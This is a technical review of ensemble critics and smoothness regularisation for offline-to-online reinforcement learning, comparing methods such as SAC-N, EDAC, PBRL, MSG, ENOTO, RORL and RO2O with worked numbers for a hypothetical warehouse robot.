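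If the critics' values for an action behave like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their expected minimum is $m - c_N\sigma$, and $c_N$ grows with $N$. For a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 8:

| Critics | $c_N$ | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 95.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 87.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 82.0 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 75.7 |

Adding critics therefore makes the value estimates more pessimistic, mostly for unfamiliar actions. Where the critics' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, taking the minimum over even 500 critics lowers the estimate by just 1.5. On HalfCheetah's "medium" data, An and colleagues found that taking the minimum lowered the values of random actions much more than those of logged ones, and that the gap widened as they added critics.

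However, going from 50 critics to 500 takes much more compute and lowers the expected minimum by only another 6.3. A team that subtracts $\beta\sigma$ can make the same change by raising $\beta$ from 2.25 to 3.04.

SAC-N averaged 84.5 over 18 locomotion datasets, compared with 73.7 for CQL and 16.2 for ordinary SAC, making it one of the best offline methods of 2021. An and colleagues tuned the number of critics, $N$, for each simulated robot using scores from the simulator, which a team without a simulator could not do. HalfCheetah needed 10 critics and most Walker2d datasets needed 20, but Hopper needed 200 to 500.

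Adding critics doesn't help every algorithm. When An and colleagues increased the number of critics in CQL from two to 100, its score on Hopper "medium" fell from 61.9 to 43.7, probably because CQL's own penalty already made its value estimates low enough.

### Critics that agree by accident

Suppose the robot's log contains strides of 30 to 40 centimetres, and the longer ones earned more reward. The critics may all extrapolate this trend to 60 centimetres and predict nearly the same value, although none was trained on strides that long. The penalty is then close to zero when it should be large.

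An and colleagues traced Hopper's appetite for critics to this kind of agreement. Take a logged action $a$ on which all critics agree, and move a distance $k$ away from it in a direction $w$. To a first approximation,

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(Q_i(s, a + kw)\big) \approx k^2\, w^\top \operatorname{Var}\big(\nabla_a Q_i(s,a)\big)\, w.$$

The disagreement at the new action thus depends on how much the critics' gradients differ, meaning the directions in which each critic's value rises fastest. Scale every gradient to length 1, and let $1-\epsilon$ be the cosine similarity of the least similar pair. An and colleagues prove that there is then a direction in which the variance is at most

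$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\,\frac{N-1}{N}\,k^2\epsilon,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of action dimensions. Hopper has three. With 50 critics, $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $k = 0.5$, the standard deviation in that direction is at most 0.04. If the gradients pointed evenly in all directions, it would be about 0.29. An actor that climbs the critics' values can easily find the direction with the small penalty.

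Their remedy is Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic (EDAC), which adds a term to the critics' loss that penalises similar gradients at logged actions:

$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq j} \big\langle \nabla_a Q_i(s,a),\, \nabla_a Q_j(s,a) \big\rangle.$$

The critics must still agree on the value of a logged action, but their values now diverge quickly for actions further from it. On Hopper "medium", 50 critics scored 7.3 without the term and 101.6 with $\eta = 1$. SAC-N needed 500 critics to reach 100.3. On Adroit's small "human" dataset for turning a pen, EDAC scored 52.1 and SAC-N scored 9.5.

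The weight $\eta$ needs tuning too. At $\eta = 5$ the Hopper "medium" score fell back to 75.5, and on Hopper's "random" data any diversification made the result worse.

An and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of rewarding the critics for disagreeing about values. With a strong version of this reward on Walker2d "expert", the critics' value estimates had standard deviations of 10.6 for logged actions and 15.1 for random ones, and the policy earned a return of 368. EDAC's standard deviations were 1.2 and 10.5, and its policy earned 5,236. A useful ensemble has to disagree much more about actions outside the log than about logged ones, so a team should track both standard deviations.

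### Penalising sampled actions directly

SAC-N never trains the critics on an unlogged action. It only lowers the targets that depend on one. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add such actions to the training batches. Their algorithm, PBRL, keeps ten critics. For a logged transition, critic $k$ trains towards

$$r + \gamma\big[Q_k(s',a') - \beta_{\text{in}}\,\sigma(s',a')\big].$$

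PBRL also draws ten actions from the current policy in each logged state. Nobody knows what these actions would have earned, so the algorithm builds a target from the critic's own output:

$$\max\big\{0,\; Q_k(s,a) - \beta_{\text{ood}}\,\sigma(s,a)\big\}.$$

Early in training, when the uncertainty estimates are still poor, $\beta_{\text{ood}}$ is 5. For the critic that valued the robot's kick at 25, the target would be $25 - 5 \times 7.2$, which is negative and so becomes 0. Once the coefficient has decayed to 0.2, the same critic's target would be about 23.6. This reduction is small, but it is applied at every update for as long as the critics disagree.

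The decay matters because the same networks also estimate the values of logged actions. When Bai and colleagues held $\beta_{\text{ood}}$ at a large constant, those values fell too. The best constant also depended on the dataset, with 1 working best on "medium" data from a single policy and 0.1 or 0.01 doing reasonably well on the more varied "medium-replay" data.

Almost all of PBRL's pessimism about values comes from the sampled actions, since $\beta_{\text{in}}$ is only 0.01. PBRL performed poorly without these actions, and sampling two per state was enough to improve it. Weight penalties, spectral normalisation (which limits how sharply a network's output can change) and low initial values did not work as substitutes. Across 15 locomotion datasets, PBRL averaged 74.4, against 67.4 for CQL. A variant that adds a fixed random network to each critic to keep the critics different averaged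 76.7 and varied less between seeds.

Wen and colleagues later combined an ensemble with smoothness regularisation in RO2O, a method designed for the switch to online learning.

### One shared target or one for each critic

In SAC-N and EDAC, every critic trains towards the same target, $r + \gamma \min_j Q_j(s',a')$. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, compare this with independent targets, where critic $i$ uses only its own estimate, $r + \gamma Q_i(s',a')$. Their algorithm, MSG, penalises disagreement only when training the actor, which maximises the critics' mean minus four or eight standard deviations.

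The choice matters more the further ahead the critics have to look. Suppose each critic makes a fresh error with standard deviation $\sigma$ at every step. A shared minimum over ten critics takes off about $1.54\sigma$ per step, and with a discount factor of 0.99 these deductions add up to $154\sigma$. With independent targets, each critic carries its own errors forward. If they are unrelated from one step to the next, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of a critic's total error is

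$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} \approx 7.1\sigma.$$

The minimum over ten such critics is only about $11\sigma$ below their mean. Using a shared target amounts to assuming that the errors at every step are in the same direction. Real errors are probably partly correlated across steps, because a critic that overrates one posture is likely to overrate similar ones.

Shared targets can also produce the opposite of pessimism. For very wide networks, Ghasemipour and colleagues derive both penalties exactly. Let the matrix $C$ describe how strongly each next-step estimate depends on each logged pair, and let $v$ be the part of a critic's random initial output that training on the log leaves in place. With $M = 1 + \gamma C + \gamma^2 C^2 + \dots$, the penalties are

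$$\text{independent: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(Mv)^2\big]}, \qquad \text{shared: } M\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[v^2\big]}.$$

The first can't be negative, but the second can because $M$ may have negative entries, and subtracting a negative penalty raises the value. This happened for at least one state-action pair in 221 of 1,000 simulated datasets. Each dataset had only 25 transitions and 60 input dimensions, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is in real logs.

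They also tested independent targets on a line of states from −1 to 1, with a policy that always moves right and a gap in the data around the middle. The critics disagreed widely about states to the left of the gap, where the policy still has to cross it, and little about states to the right, as an uncertainty estimate for long-run value should. The shared minimum also gave a reasonable lower bound here, so it doesn't fail on every problem.

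In AntMaze, agents with shared targets failed completely on the medium and large mazes, with either 4 or 64 critics. MSG differs from those versions by two lines of code, and it outscored IQL.

| AntMaze dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

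(These are scores for the best settings on each dataset, and a team with only a log would have trouble finding those settings.)

The compounding penalty is a plausible explanation. Ghasemipour and colleagues rescaled the AntMaze rewards to −2 per step and +2 at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a route that reaches the goal in 300 steps is worth about 10 more than never reaching it. A shared penalty of 0.1 per step along the route subtracts 9.5, which nearly cancels the advantage.

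In locomotion, rewards arrive at every step, and Ghasemipour and colleagues consider the logs similar to demonstrations, so a policy can do well by staying close to the logged behaviour. Their locomotion results for the shared minimum are hard to interpret. With four critics, they describe it as on par with MSG in the main text but far worse in the appendix. With 64 critics, its performance dropped on 7 of 12 datasets. They also gave their critics a CQL-style penalty in some settings, and An and colleagues had found that CQL got worse with extra critics. SAC-N's good scores suggest that a shared minimum can work for locomotion when it is the only source of pessimism.

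Independent targets don't remove the need for other constraints. Ghasemipour and colleagues found the CQL-style penalty necessary when the log was narrow, for example because it held only expert data, and when small deviations hurt performance, as on Hopper and Walker2d. A year of data from one hand-written controller is also narrow.

### What the ensemble does after the switch

Once the robot starts learning online, a penalty based on disagreement shrinks without anyone adjusting it, because the critics' value estimates for new actions converge as data arrive. This is an advantage over CQL's penalty, which stays in force until someone removes it. Removing it can make the value estimates jump.

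Lee and colleagues built the first ensemble designed for the switch from offline to online learning. They pretrained several agents separately with CQL, merged them into one agent that uses the average of their critics, and fine-tuned it without CQL's penalty. The ensemble's pessimism comes from pretraining, not from a penalty on disagreement, and averaging dilutes individual critics' errors. If four critics value an unfamiliar action at 10 and the fifth at 25, the average is 13. They paired the ensemble with balanced replay, a rule for choosing which logged data to keep training on.

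*ENOTO* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the minimum over the critics through the switch to online training and then relaxes it. It pretrains ten critics with CQL for a million updates, using their minimum in the targets. At the switch it removes CQL's penalty but keeps the ensemble, which leaves SAC with ten critics. On Walker2d "medium-expert", changing from ordinary CQL to ordinary SAC made the values swing sharply and the return fall. With ten critics in both phases, the values moved much less and the return didn't drop.

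The minimum over ten critics was too pessimistic for fast online learning, so Zhao and colleagues compared other targets. The plain mean worked very well on HalfCheetah but made learning unstable on Walker2d and Hopper. They chose to take the lower value in each of the 45 possible pairs of critics and average the results. In the earlier example, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 8, this raises the expected target from 87.7 to 95.5. On average, this target is as pessimistic as the minimum of two critics, but it is much less noisy. Where the critics agree, the target hardly changes, which may be why the transition is smooth.

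The last component uses the ensemble's disagreement to aid exploration. ENOTO does this with SUNRISE, an existing method that weights TD targets by their uncertainty. Of the three exploration methods that Zhao and colleagues tried, SUNRISE gave the highest overall return.

The ENOTO experiments fine-tuned on nine locomotion datasets without replaying the logged data. Each run lasted 250,000 steps, which would take the warehouse robot about 83 minutes. ENOTO improved faster than the other methods on most datasets. The experiments' five-critic version of Lee and colleagues' method came second on some datasets but was unstable. The exception to the good results was Hopper "medium-expert", where most methods' performance dropped and Cal-QL's held steady.

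ENOTO also did well on AntMaze, although shared minimum targets had failed there in Ghasemipour and colleagues' tests. Zhao and colleagues started from LAPO for these tasks, an offline algorithm that keeps the policy close to logged actions, so the pessimism didn't have to come from the ensemble alone. They also kept the logged data in the training set.

Other evidence is less favourable. Wang and colleagues saw lasting drops with ten critics, and Guo and colleagues measured widely scattered errors in ENOTO. An ensemble doesn't guarantee a safe switch to online training, and ten critics can be too many or too few for a given task. Comparing the pretrained values with measured returns before any online update is a better guide than copying $N$ from a benchmark.

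### Whether disagreement measures uncertainty

Bai and colleagues checked their ensemble on Walker2d by changing the logged actions. Disagreement was lowest for the logged actions, slightly higher with a little noise added, and high for very noisy or random actions. This supports using disagreement to rank actions by familiarity. Bai and colleagues also relate the ensemble's standard deviation to the confidence width used in proofs for linear MDPs. Neither result shows that a standard deviation of 8 means a typical error of 8.

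*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that the size of an ensemble's disagreement matches the true uncertainty. If the training objective completely determines the network's function, all members converge to the same function, and their disagreement falls below the true uncertainty. If it doesn't, the disagreement is noise left over from the random starting weights. In a linear example, the correct variance at an input $x$ is $\tau^2\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$, where $P_N x$ is the part of the input that the data leave undetermined and $\tau$ is the spread of plausible weights before seeing any data. The ensemble's variance is $\alpha^2\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$, where $\alpha$ is a training setting. If $\alpha$ is a tenth of $\tau$, the ensemble's standard deviation is a tenth of the correct value.

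The penalties in the formulas that Ghasemipour and colleagues derived also consist entirely of leftover initial noise. But this criticism is less serious for pessimistic pretraining than it might seem. In the linear example, both variances contain the same factor $\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$, so the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly. A well-chosen $\beta$ can then correct the scale, though no $\beta$ can help where the critics have converged on the same wrong value.

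*UNIQ* (2026) takes a more favourable view of ensemble disagreement, treating it as a reliable signal of unfamiliar data whose scale depends on the task. It corrects the scale with conformal calibration, a family of methods that use errors on held-out data to set the width of an uncertainty interval. In offline-to-online RL, however, held-out data from the log resemble the rest of the log, so a scale that fits them may be wrong in states that the robot reaches only after deployment.

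Taking a separate minimum over the ensemble for each action also discards information about how errors on different actions are correlated. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalises SAC-N by treating each critic's values for all actions in a state as one vector and optimising against a set of plausible vectors, which can preserve this information.

A team can test its ensemble during warm-up, while the frozen policy collects data. For each new state-action pair, it can compare the critics' disagreement with the gap between their mean estimate and the measured return. The rank correlation between disagreement and this gap should at least exceed the moderate correlations that Guo and colleagues obtained from simple distances to the logged data. If it doesn't, the penalty adds overhead without identifying the values likely to be wrong.

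### What an ensemble costs

The published timings come from different graphics cards and tasks, so they are comparable only within each study.

| Study | Method | Seconds per 1,000 updates | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | SAC, 2 critics | 21.4 | 1.3 GB |
| | CQL | 38.2 | 1.4 GB |
| | EDAC | 30.8 | 1.8 GB |
| | SAC-N, 500 critics | 44.1 | 5.1 GB |
| Bai and colleagues | CQL | 30.3 | 1.1 GB |
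| | PBRL, 10 critics | 52.1 | 1.7 GB |

Five hundred critics took only about twice as long as two because a graphics card can evaluate small networks in parallel. But on an older card, Ghasemipour and colleagues found that 64 separate critics trained at about a ninth of the speed of one. Large networks, such as those that process camera images, also leave less room for parallel copies.

Sharing most of a network between the ensemble's members takes much less compute. With 64 outputs on one shared network, training ran at 88% of the single-critic speed. However, all three kinds of shared ensemble that Ghasemipour and colleagues tried were unreliable on AntMaze, failing with most settings, though some did well on locomotion. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues this line of work with a network that produces several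 value estimates at once. Such designs need testing on long tasks with rare rewards, because locomotion scores didn't reveal the earlier failures.

The compute needed for training also limits research on the uncertainty question. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), a study of ensembles that predict future observations, trained three members for about 5% as many optimiser steps as the original model. Their held-out errors were roughly twice the original's, and the study leaves open whether the uncertainty estimates of fully trained members would behave the same way.

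Online learning also limits how long each update can take. A robot that acts 50 times a second and makes one update per action needs 1,000 updates every 20 seconds, and every method in the table is slower than that. The robot can keep walking while a separate computer updates the critics, because choosing an action needs only the actor. However, the updates will lag behind the data unless the team uses faster hardware or makes fewer updates per step.

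## Making the policy and value estimates smooth under small state changes

A critic can assign very different values to two postures that differ by a tenth of a degree at one joint, and an actor can output very different torques for them. An ensemble's penalty lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, but it doesn't rule out such jumps. They matter more after the switch to online learning, when nearly every posture the warehouse robot reaches differs slightly from the logged ones. Smoothness regularisation adds a training term that discourages large changes in the critic's and policy's outputs when the state changes slightly.

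### A defence against wrong sensor readings

The version that matters here began as a remedy for a different problem. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, wanted offline policies that keep working when the observations are wrong, through sensor error or a deliberate attack. They trained CQL on Walker2d "medium" data and then searched around each logged state for the false reading that changed the policy most. The search stayed inside a perturbation ball,

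$$\mathbb{B}(s,\epsilon) = \{\hat s : \max_k |\hat s_k - s_k| \le \epsilon\},$$

so no coordinate $k$ of the state could move by more than $\epsilon$. They normalised the observations first, which makes an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 a tenth of a standard deviation in each coordinate. CQL's values moved further from the originals as $\epsilon$ grew from 0.05 to 0.14. After retraining with a smoothness term, the values varied less and the return held up better, especially under large perturbations.

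Smoothing can also make dangerous states look safe. Suppose the log contains the robot walking safely along the edge of a loading dock, in states with a value of 10. A few centimetres further out it falls, and the true value is −50. Because the log contains no falls, a term that gives neighbouring states similar values will assign a value near 10 to the states just past the edge.

RORL therefore combines smoothing with an ensemble and a penalty on unfamiliar states. Its critics train towards the shared minimum target of SAC-N. For a logged pair $(s,a)$ and a perturbed state $\hat s$, let $\delta = Q_i(\hat s,a) - Q_i(s,a)$ be the change in critic $i$'s value. The smoothness loss for that critic is

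$$\max_{\hat s \in \mathbb{B}(s,\epsilon)} \Big[(1-\tau)\,\max(\delta,0)^2 + \tau\,\min(\delta,0)^2\Big].$$

With $\tau = 0.2$, the penalty is 20 if the critic values a perturbed state 5 higher than the logged state, but only 5 if it values it 5 lower. Increases are penalized more because the usual concern in offline RL is values that are too high. This asymmetry can backfire because the critic can also shrink the difference by raising the value of the logged state. Yang and colleagues tested $\tau$ at 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 on Walker2d "medium", and only 0.2 did better than leaving out the critic's smoothness loss.

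The actor has a smoothness term too, which penalises the Jeffreys divergence between its action distributions at $s$ and $\hat s$. This is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. A further loss, the OOD penalty, handles the loading dock. The algorithm draws an action $\hat a$ from the current policy at the perturbed state and trains each critic towards

$$Q_i(\hat s,\hat a) - \lambda\,u(\hat s,\hat a),$$

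where $u$ is the standard deviation of the ensemble. PBRL does the same with new actions at logged states, whereas RORL moves the state as well. On most Hopper datasets and some Walker2d ones, $\lambda$ decays during training as it does in PBRL, for example from 2 to 0.1 on Hopper "medium".

### "Worst case" means the worst of twenty

RORL approximates the maximum over $\hat s$ by drawing 10 or 20 random states from the ball and keeping the one with the largest loss, so training may miss the most damaging perturbation.

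A random sample of perturbations can miss most of the possible damage. If a critic is locally linear and equally sensitive to each of Walker2d's 17 state coordinates, the worst perturbation moves all 17 to their limits in the harmful direction. In a random perturbation, the effects of the coordinates partly cancel, so the largest change among 20 samples is typically about 30% of the maximum.

Yang and colleagues also trained a version that uses gradients to find worse perturbations. Its policies were very similar in quality, but training took 72.7 seconds per 1,000 updates instead of 29.6, even though it ran the gradient search only half the time. Averaging over the samples instead of using the worst one made the policy less robust to large perturbations. With only one sample per state, the policy was still far more robust than ten-critic SAC. But at test time, gradient-based attacks did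 more harm than sampled ones, so the trained policies still have weak points that random sampling doesn't find.

### How much of RORL's robustness comes from smoothing

RORL averaged 85.7 over 15 locomotion datasets with ten critics, compared with 82.9 for EDAC with up to 50 critics and 50.8 for SAC with ten. RORL's settings differ from dataset to dataset, which helps its average but would be hard to reproduce without a simulator for testing.

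To measure robustness, Yang and colleagues averaged each policy's score over perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.3. The perturbations were random noise and four attacks that exploit knowledge of the policy or critic. These are the results on "medium" data, with ten critics for every method.

| Task | Perturbation | RORL | EDAC | SAC, 10 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Random noise | 58.6 | 59.2 | 60.1 |
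| | Average of all five | 43.6 | 40.0 | 41.1 |
| Walker2d | Random noise | 94.1 | 95.1 | 48.2 |
| | Average of all five | 71.2 | 59.7 | 31.2 |
| Hopper | Random noise | 84.8 | 72.2 | 0.8 |
| | Average of all five | 60.7 | 49.9 | 1.0 |

The rows for random perturbations represent ordinary sensor noise better than the averages do, and in those rows RORL beats EDAC only on Hopper. RORL's advantage is mostly against an adversary, which a warehouse robot is less likely to face than ordinary noise.

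Smoothing also contributes less to the gains than RORL's subtitle, *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Smoothing*, might suggest. Yang and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time on Walker2d "medium".

| Version | Average over the five perturbations |
|---|---|
| Full RORL | 71.2 |
| Without critic smoothing | 68.7 |
| Without policy smoothing | 65.3 |
| OOD penalty at logged states only | 52.4 |
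| Without the OOD penalty | 45.2 |

Removing the OOD penalty lowered the score by 26 points, while removing either smoothness term lowered it by 6 or less. Adding both smoothness terms to EDAC, which has no OOD penalty, made it slightly more robust to the largest perturbations but significantly worse overall.

On HalfCheetah, Yang and colleagues switch off the OOD penalty because they consider ten critics pessimistic enough already, so RORL becomes ten-critic SAC plus smoothing. It averages 74.0 over the five HalfCheetah datasets, compared with 73.8 for ten-critic SAC without smoothing. Smoothing therefore made no visible difference to the pretrained policy's score on clean observations for that robot.

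### RO2O as a procedure

Wen and colleagues used this combination in both offline training and the online learning that follows. Their algorithm, RO2O, keeps ten critics $Q_1, \dots, Q_{10}$ and one actor $\pi$.

1. Draw a batch of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ from the current data.
2. For each state, draw 10 to 20 perturbed states $\hat s$ from a ball with a radius between 0.001 and 0.01.
3. Sample an action $a'$ from the actor at $s'$ and compute the TD target $y = r + \gamma\big[\min_j Q_{\bar\theta_j}(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a' \mid s')\big]$.
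4. Update the critics with their combined loss, then the actor with its own.
5. Move the slow copies of the critics, with parameters $\bar\theta_j$, a little towards the current ones.

The combined loss for critic $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{Q_i} = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_i(s,a) - y)^2\big] + \beta_Q\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} + \beta_{\text{ood}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood},i}.$$

The smoothness part uses the largest change over the ensemble,

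$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{j}\,\big(Q_j(\hat s,a) - Q_j(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

so its gradient goes to whichever critic is least smooth at that state. RORL, by contrast, smooths every critic separately. The weight $\beta_Q$ is only 0.0001. The OOD part follows RORL, with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood},i} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)}\Big[\big(Q_i(\hat s,\hat a) - t_i\big)^2\Big], \qquad t_i = Q_i(\hat s,\hat a) - \lambda\,u(\hat s,\hat a),$$

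where the update treats the target $t_i$ as a constant.

The actor minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\min_j Q_j(s,a) + \alpha\log\pi(a \mid s) + \beta_P\, D_{\text{JS}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)\Big],$$

with $a$ drawn from $\pi$. The equation as printed lacks the minus sign on the first term. Anyone who implemented it literally would train the robot to choose the actions with the lowest values.

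$D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each distribution with an equal mixture $M$ of the two:

$$D_{\text{JS}}(P \,\|\, P') = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P' \,\|\, M).$$

If two normal action distributions have the same standard deviation and means five standard deviations apart, the Jeffreys divergence that RORL uses is 12.5. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can never exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so it penalizes an occasional large jump in the policy much less. For small differences, it is about a quarter of the Jeffreys value, so a $\beta_P$ tuned for one doesn't carry over to the other. A team that reuses existing code should check which divergence the code computes.

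In the first phase, RO2O trains on the logged data. In the second, the pretrained actor acts in the environment, the algorithm stores the new transitions in a new buffer, and the same updates continue on them for 250,000 steps. RO2O has no separate stage for recalibrating the critics and doesn't keep a frozen copy of the old policy. With only 10 to 20 draws per state, the perturbed states can't cover the whole ball, though Wen and colleagues call them adversarial.

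### Scores before and after the switch

On Hopper "medium", RO2O's pretrained policy scores 104.95, nearly the same as RORL's 104.8. On the large AntMaze "play" dataset, RO2O scores 61.33 and RORL scores 16.3. Both methods have a smoothness term and an OOD penalty, so the difference on that maze probably comes from other choices, such as the targets or the weight on imitating logged actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues scored higher on the same dataset with 64 critics and no smoothing.

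Wen and colleagues ran the online phase with five seeds and report stable learning with significant improvement over the pretrained policy. They say fine-tuning proceeds without an initial drop in performance, but in their test with a synthetic distribution shift, every method's performance dropped, including RO2O's.

These results are compatible if the ordinary benchmark tasks involve a fairly mild shift. The promise then applies to those tasks, but not necessarily to a robot about to encounter states far from those in the log. Zhou and colleagues conclude that methods without the log can't always avoid an initial dip in performance, and this applies to RO2O as well.

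The AntMaze comparison has another weakness, which is that the Cal-QL baseline scores close to zero in Wen and colleagues' runs. Cal-QL differs from CQL only in being less pessimistic, and in the AntMaze results that Yang and colleagues tabulate, plain CQL scores 61.2 and 53.7 on the two medium-maze datasets after offline training. It would be odd if less pessimism destroyed the ability to reach the goal. On the large mazes, CQL itself scores only about 15, so a low Cal-QL score is less surprising there. This check is indirect because it compares different algorithms in different runs. Still, the near-zero scores look more like a problem with settings or implementation than a limit of the method, so RO2O's lead over Cal-QL on these tasks deserves little weight.

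### Does the algorithm really stay the same?

RO2O's main selling point, according to Wen and colleagues, is that it adapts online "without requiring special changes to the learning objective". This would be an advantage, since many drops in performance begin when a team swaps one training rule for another. On the locomotion tasks, the claim is fair if it refers only to the form of the losses. The critics and the actor minimise the same expressions before and after the switch to online training, so there is no jump like the one from CQL to SAC.

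Online, the OOD penalty decays and the algorithm discards the offline buffer, so every update uses new data. On AntMaze, Wen and colleagues also adjust the weights on imitating logged actions and describe an online TD target that uses the maximum over the ensemble. For the robot's untried kick, changing from the minimum of the five critics to the maximum would raise the estimate in the target from 4 to 25, replacing pessimism with optimism at the most delicate point in training. This may help in a maze where rewards are rare and the agent has to explore, or the description may be an error like the missing minus sign. A team should check the code before using this target.

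The decaying penalty is the least troubling of these changes. Wen and colleagues removed the OOD penalty in an ablation on two tasks with three seeds. Offline training failed to produce a good policy without it, but removing it online made almost no difference. That result would be expected if live data correct the critics' overestimates, because the critics learn to lower the value of an overvalued kick when the robot tries it and falls. Two tasks are too few to show that the penalty is always unnecessary online, and a team whose robot must not fall would have reason to keep it.

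RO2O also turns off the OOD penalty from the start on the HalfCheetah tasks, as RORL does. On these tasks, RO2O is a ten-critic SAC with smoothness terms, so it closely resembles ENOTO's fine-tuning phase. A smooth offline-to-online transition on HalfCheetah therefore isn't evidence for the OOD penalty, and it isn't strong evidence for smoothing either without a comparison against the same ensemble with no smoothing.

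### Why a smooth policy can still collapse

RORL's smoothing addresses small errors in the observed state, whereas RO2O must also handle new states reached during fine-tuning. A small sensor error doesn't change the robot's true posture, so the best action stays the same and smoothness is the right property. During fine-tuning, the robot really is in a new state, whose correct value and best action may differ from those of the nearest logged state. Smoothing then helps only to the extent that neighbouring states have similar values and best actions.

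The neighbourhoods are also tiny. If a joint angle has a standard deviation of 10 degrees in the log, a radius of 0.01 covers a tenth of a degree. A joint turning at 200 degrees per second moves 4 degrees between control steps at 50 steps per second, which is 40 times the radius. The training terms therefore don't directly constrain the network at most of the states a new gait will produce. They may still encourage it to extrapolate gently, and the online updates apply the same terms around each new state once it is in the buffer. But the radii alone don't guarantee gentle extrapolation. For linear MDPs, Wen and colleagues do prove bounds that involve smoothness.

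RORL's large-perturbation results may not transfer either, because Yang and colleagues trained those policies with radii up to 0.07. They also tested the small-radius policies under perturbations of up to 0.05, and on most tasks these policies lost performance more slowly than EDAC or ten-critic SAC. So some robustness extends several times beyond the training radius, but these tests don't establish whether it extends as far as a new gait.

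A deeper limitation is that smoothing compares the policy at two states at one moment, while a performance drop is a change over time. The term $D_{\text{JS}}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s))$ does not keep the policy close to its earlier versions. A perfectly smooth policy can also be useless, such as one that makes a robot apply the same unhelpful torque in every posture. In the experiments by Cho and colleagues, the penalty that reduced collapses instead held the actor near the pretrained policy.

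Smoothing could still reduce the drop indirectly. If an overvalued unseen state of the kind Wang and colleagues describe is very close to a logged one, a smooth critic gives it a lower, more accurate value from the start. A smooth policy also keeps a robot's actions roughly the same after a slight disturbance, which may keep the robot closer to the logged states. Comparing fine-tuning runs with the same critics and data but different values of $\beta_P$ and $\beta_Q$ would separate these effects from the ensemble's.

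### Contacts and walls

Smoothing is likely to hurt performance wherever the correct action or value changes abruptly between nearby states. A legged robot needs different torques just before and just after its foot lands, and a gripper that closes a millimetre too far from a parcel misses it. In a maze, two points on opposite sides of a wall can be close together but have very different distances to the goal.

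How much harm depends on the weight. Suppose two neighbouring states with the same logged action have true values of 10 and 4, both are in the log, and each perturbation lands exactly on the other. If the critic shifts both estimates towards each other by $x$, the total loss is

$$2x^2 + 2\beta_Q(6 - 2x)^2, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad x = \frac{12\beta_Q}{1 + 4\beta_Q}.$$

With $\beta_Q = 0.0001$, the setting RO2O uses, the shift is about 0.001, and the jump remains in the critic's estimates. With $\beta_Q = 0.1$ the shift is 0.86, so the estimates become 9.14 and 4.86. RO2O's smoothing penalty is therefore too weak to erase a jump that is clear in the data. It has the most influence where the log covers only one side of the jump, as at the loading dock, because the TD loss doesn't counteract it there.

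The actor's term is a bigger concern because RORL gives it a weight of 0.1 to 1 on locomotion tasks. Its effect at the moment of contact depends heavily on what the robot observes. If the observation includes a contact sensor that reads 0 or 1, the two readings are at least two standard deviations apart after normalisation, so no ball with a radius of 0.01 contains both. The policy can then change sharply at contact without penalty. If the robot has to infer contact from joint angles, the two situations may lie within one ball, in which case smoothing will push the policy to act similarly in both.

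Maze walls are probably a smaller problem at these radii than they seem. With a standard deviation of 8 metres in the ant's position, a radius of 0.01 is 8 centimetres, much less than the width of a corridor, so the perturbed state will normally be in the same corridor as the original.

The experiments are consistent with this but don't settle it. Yang and colleagues added both smoothness terms to IQL, with a critic weight of 0.01 or 0.1 and radii of 0.01 for the critic and 0.03 for the policy.

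| AntMaze dataset | IQL | IQL with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 87.5 | 92.3 |
| U-shaped, diverse | 62.2 | 64.0 |
| Medium, play | 71.2 | 75.3 |
| Medium, diverse | 70.0 | 74.3 |
| Large, play | 39.6 | 38.3 |
| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 40.0 |

Scores rise on the four smaller-maze datasets and fall on both large ones. The medium mazes also have walls, so walls alone can't explain the pattern. The 7.5-point fall on the last dataset is also within the spread of 7.8 over three seeds. Yang and colleagues suggest that smoothing raises scores by helping a rare reward spread to neighbouring states. The falls could come from small value errors adding up over the longer routes of a large maze, but three seeds are weak evidence for that explanation.

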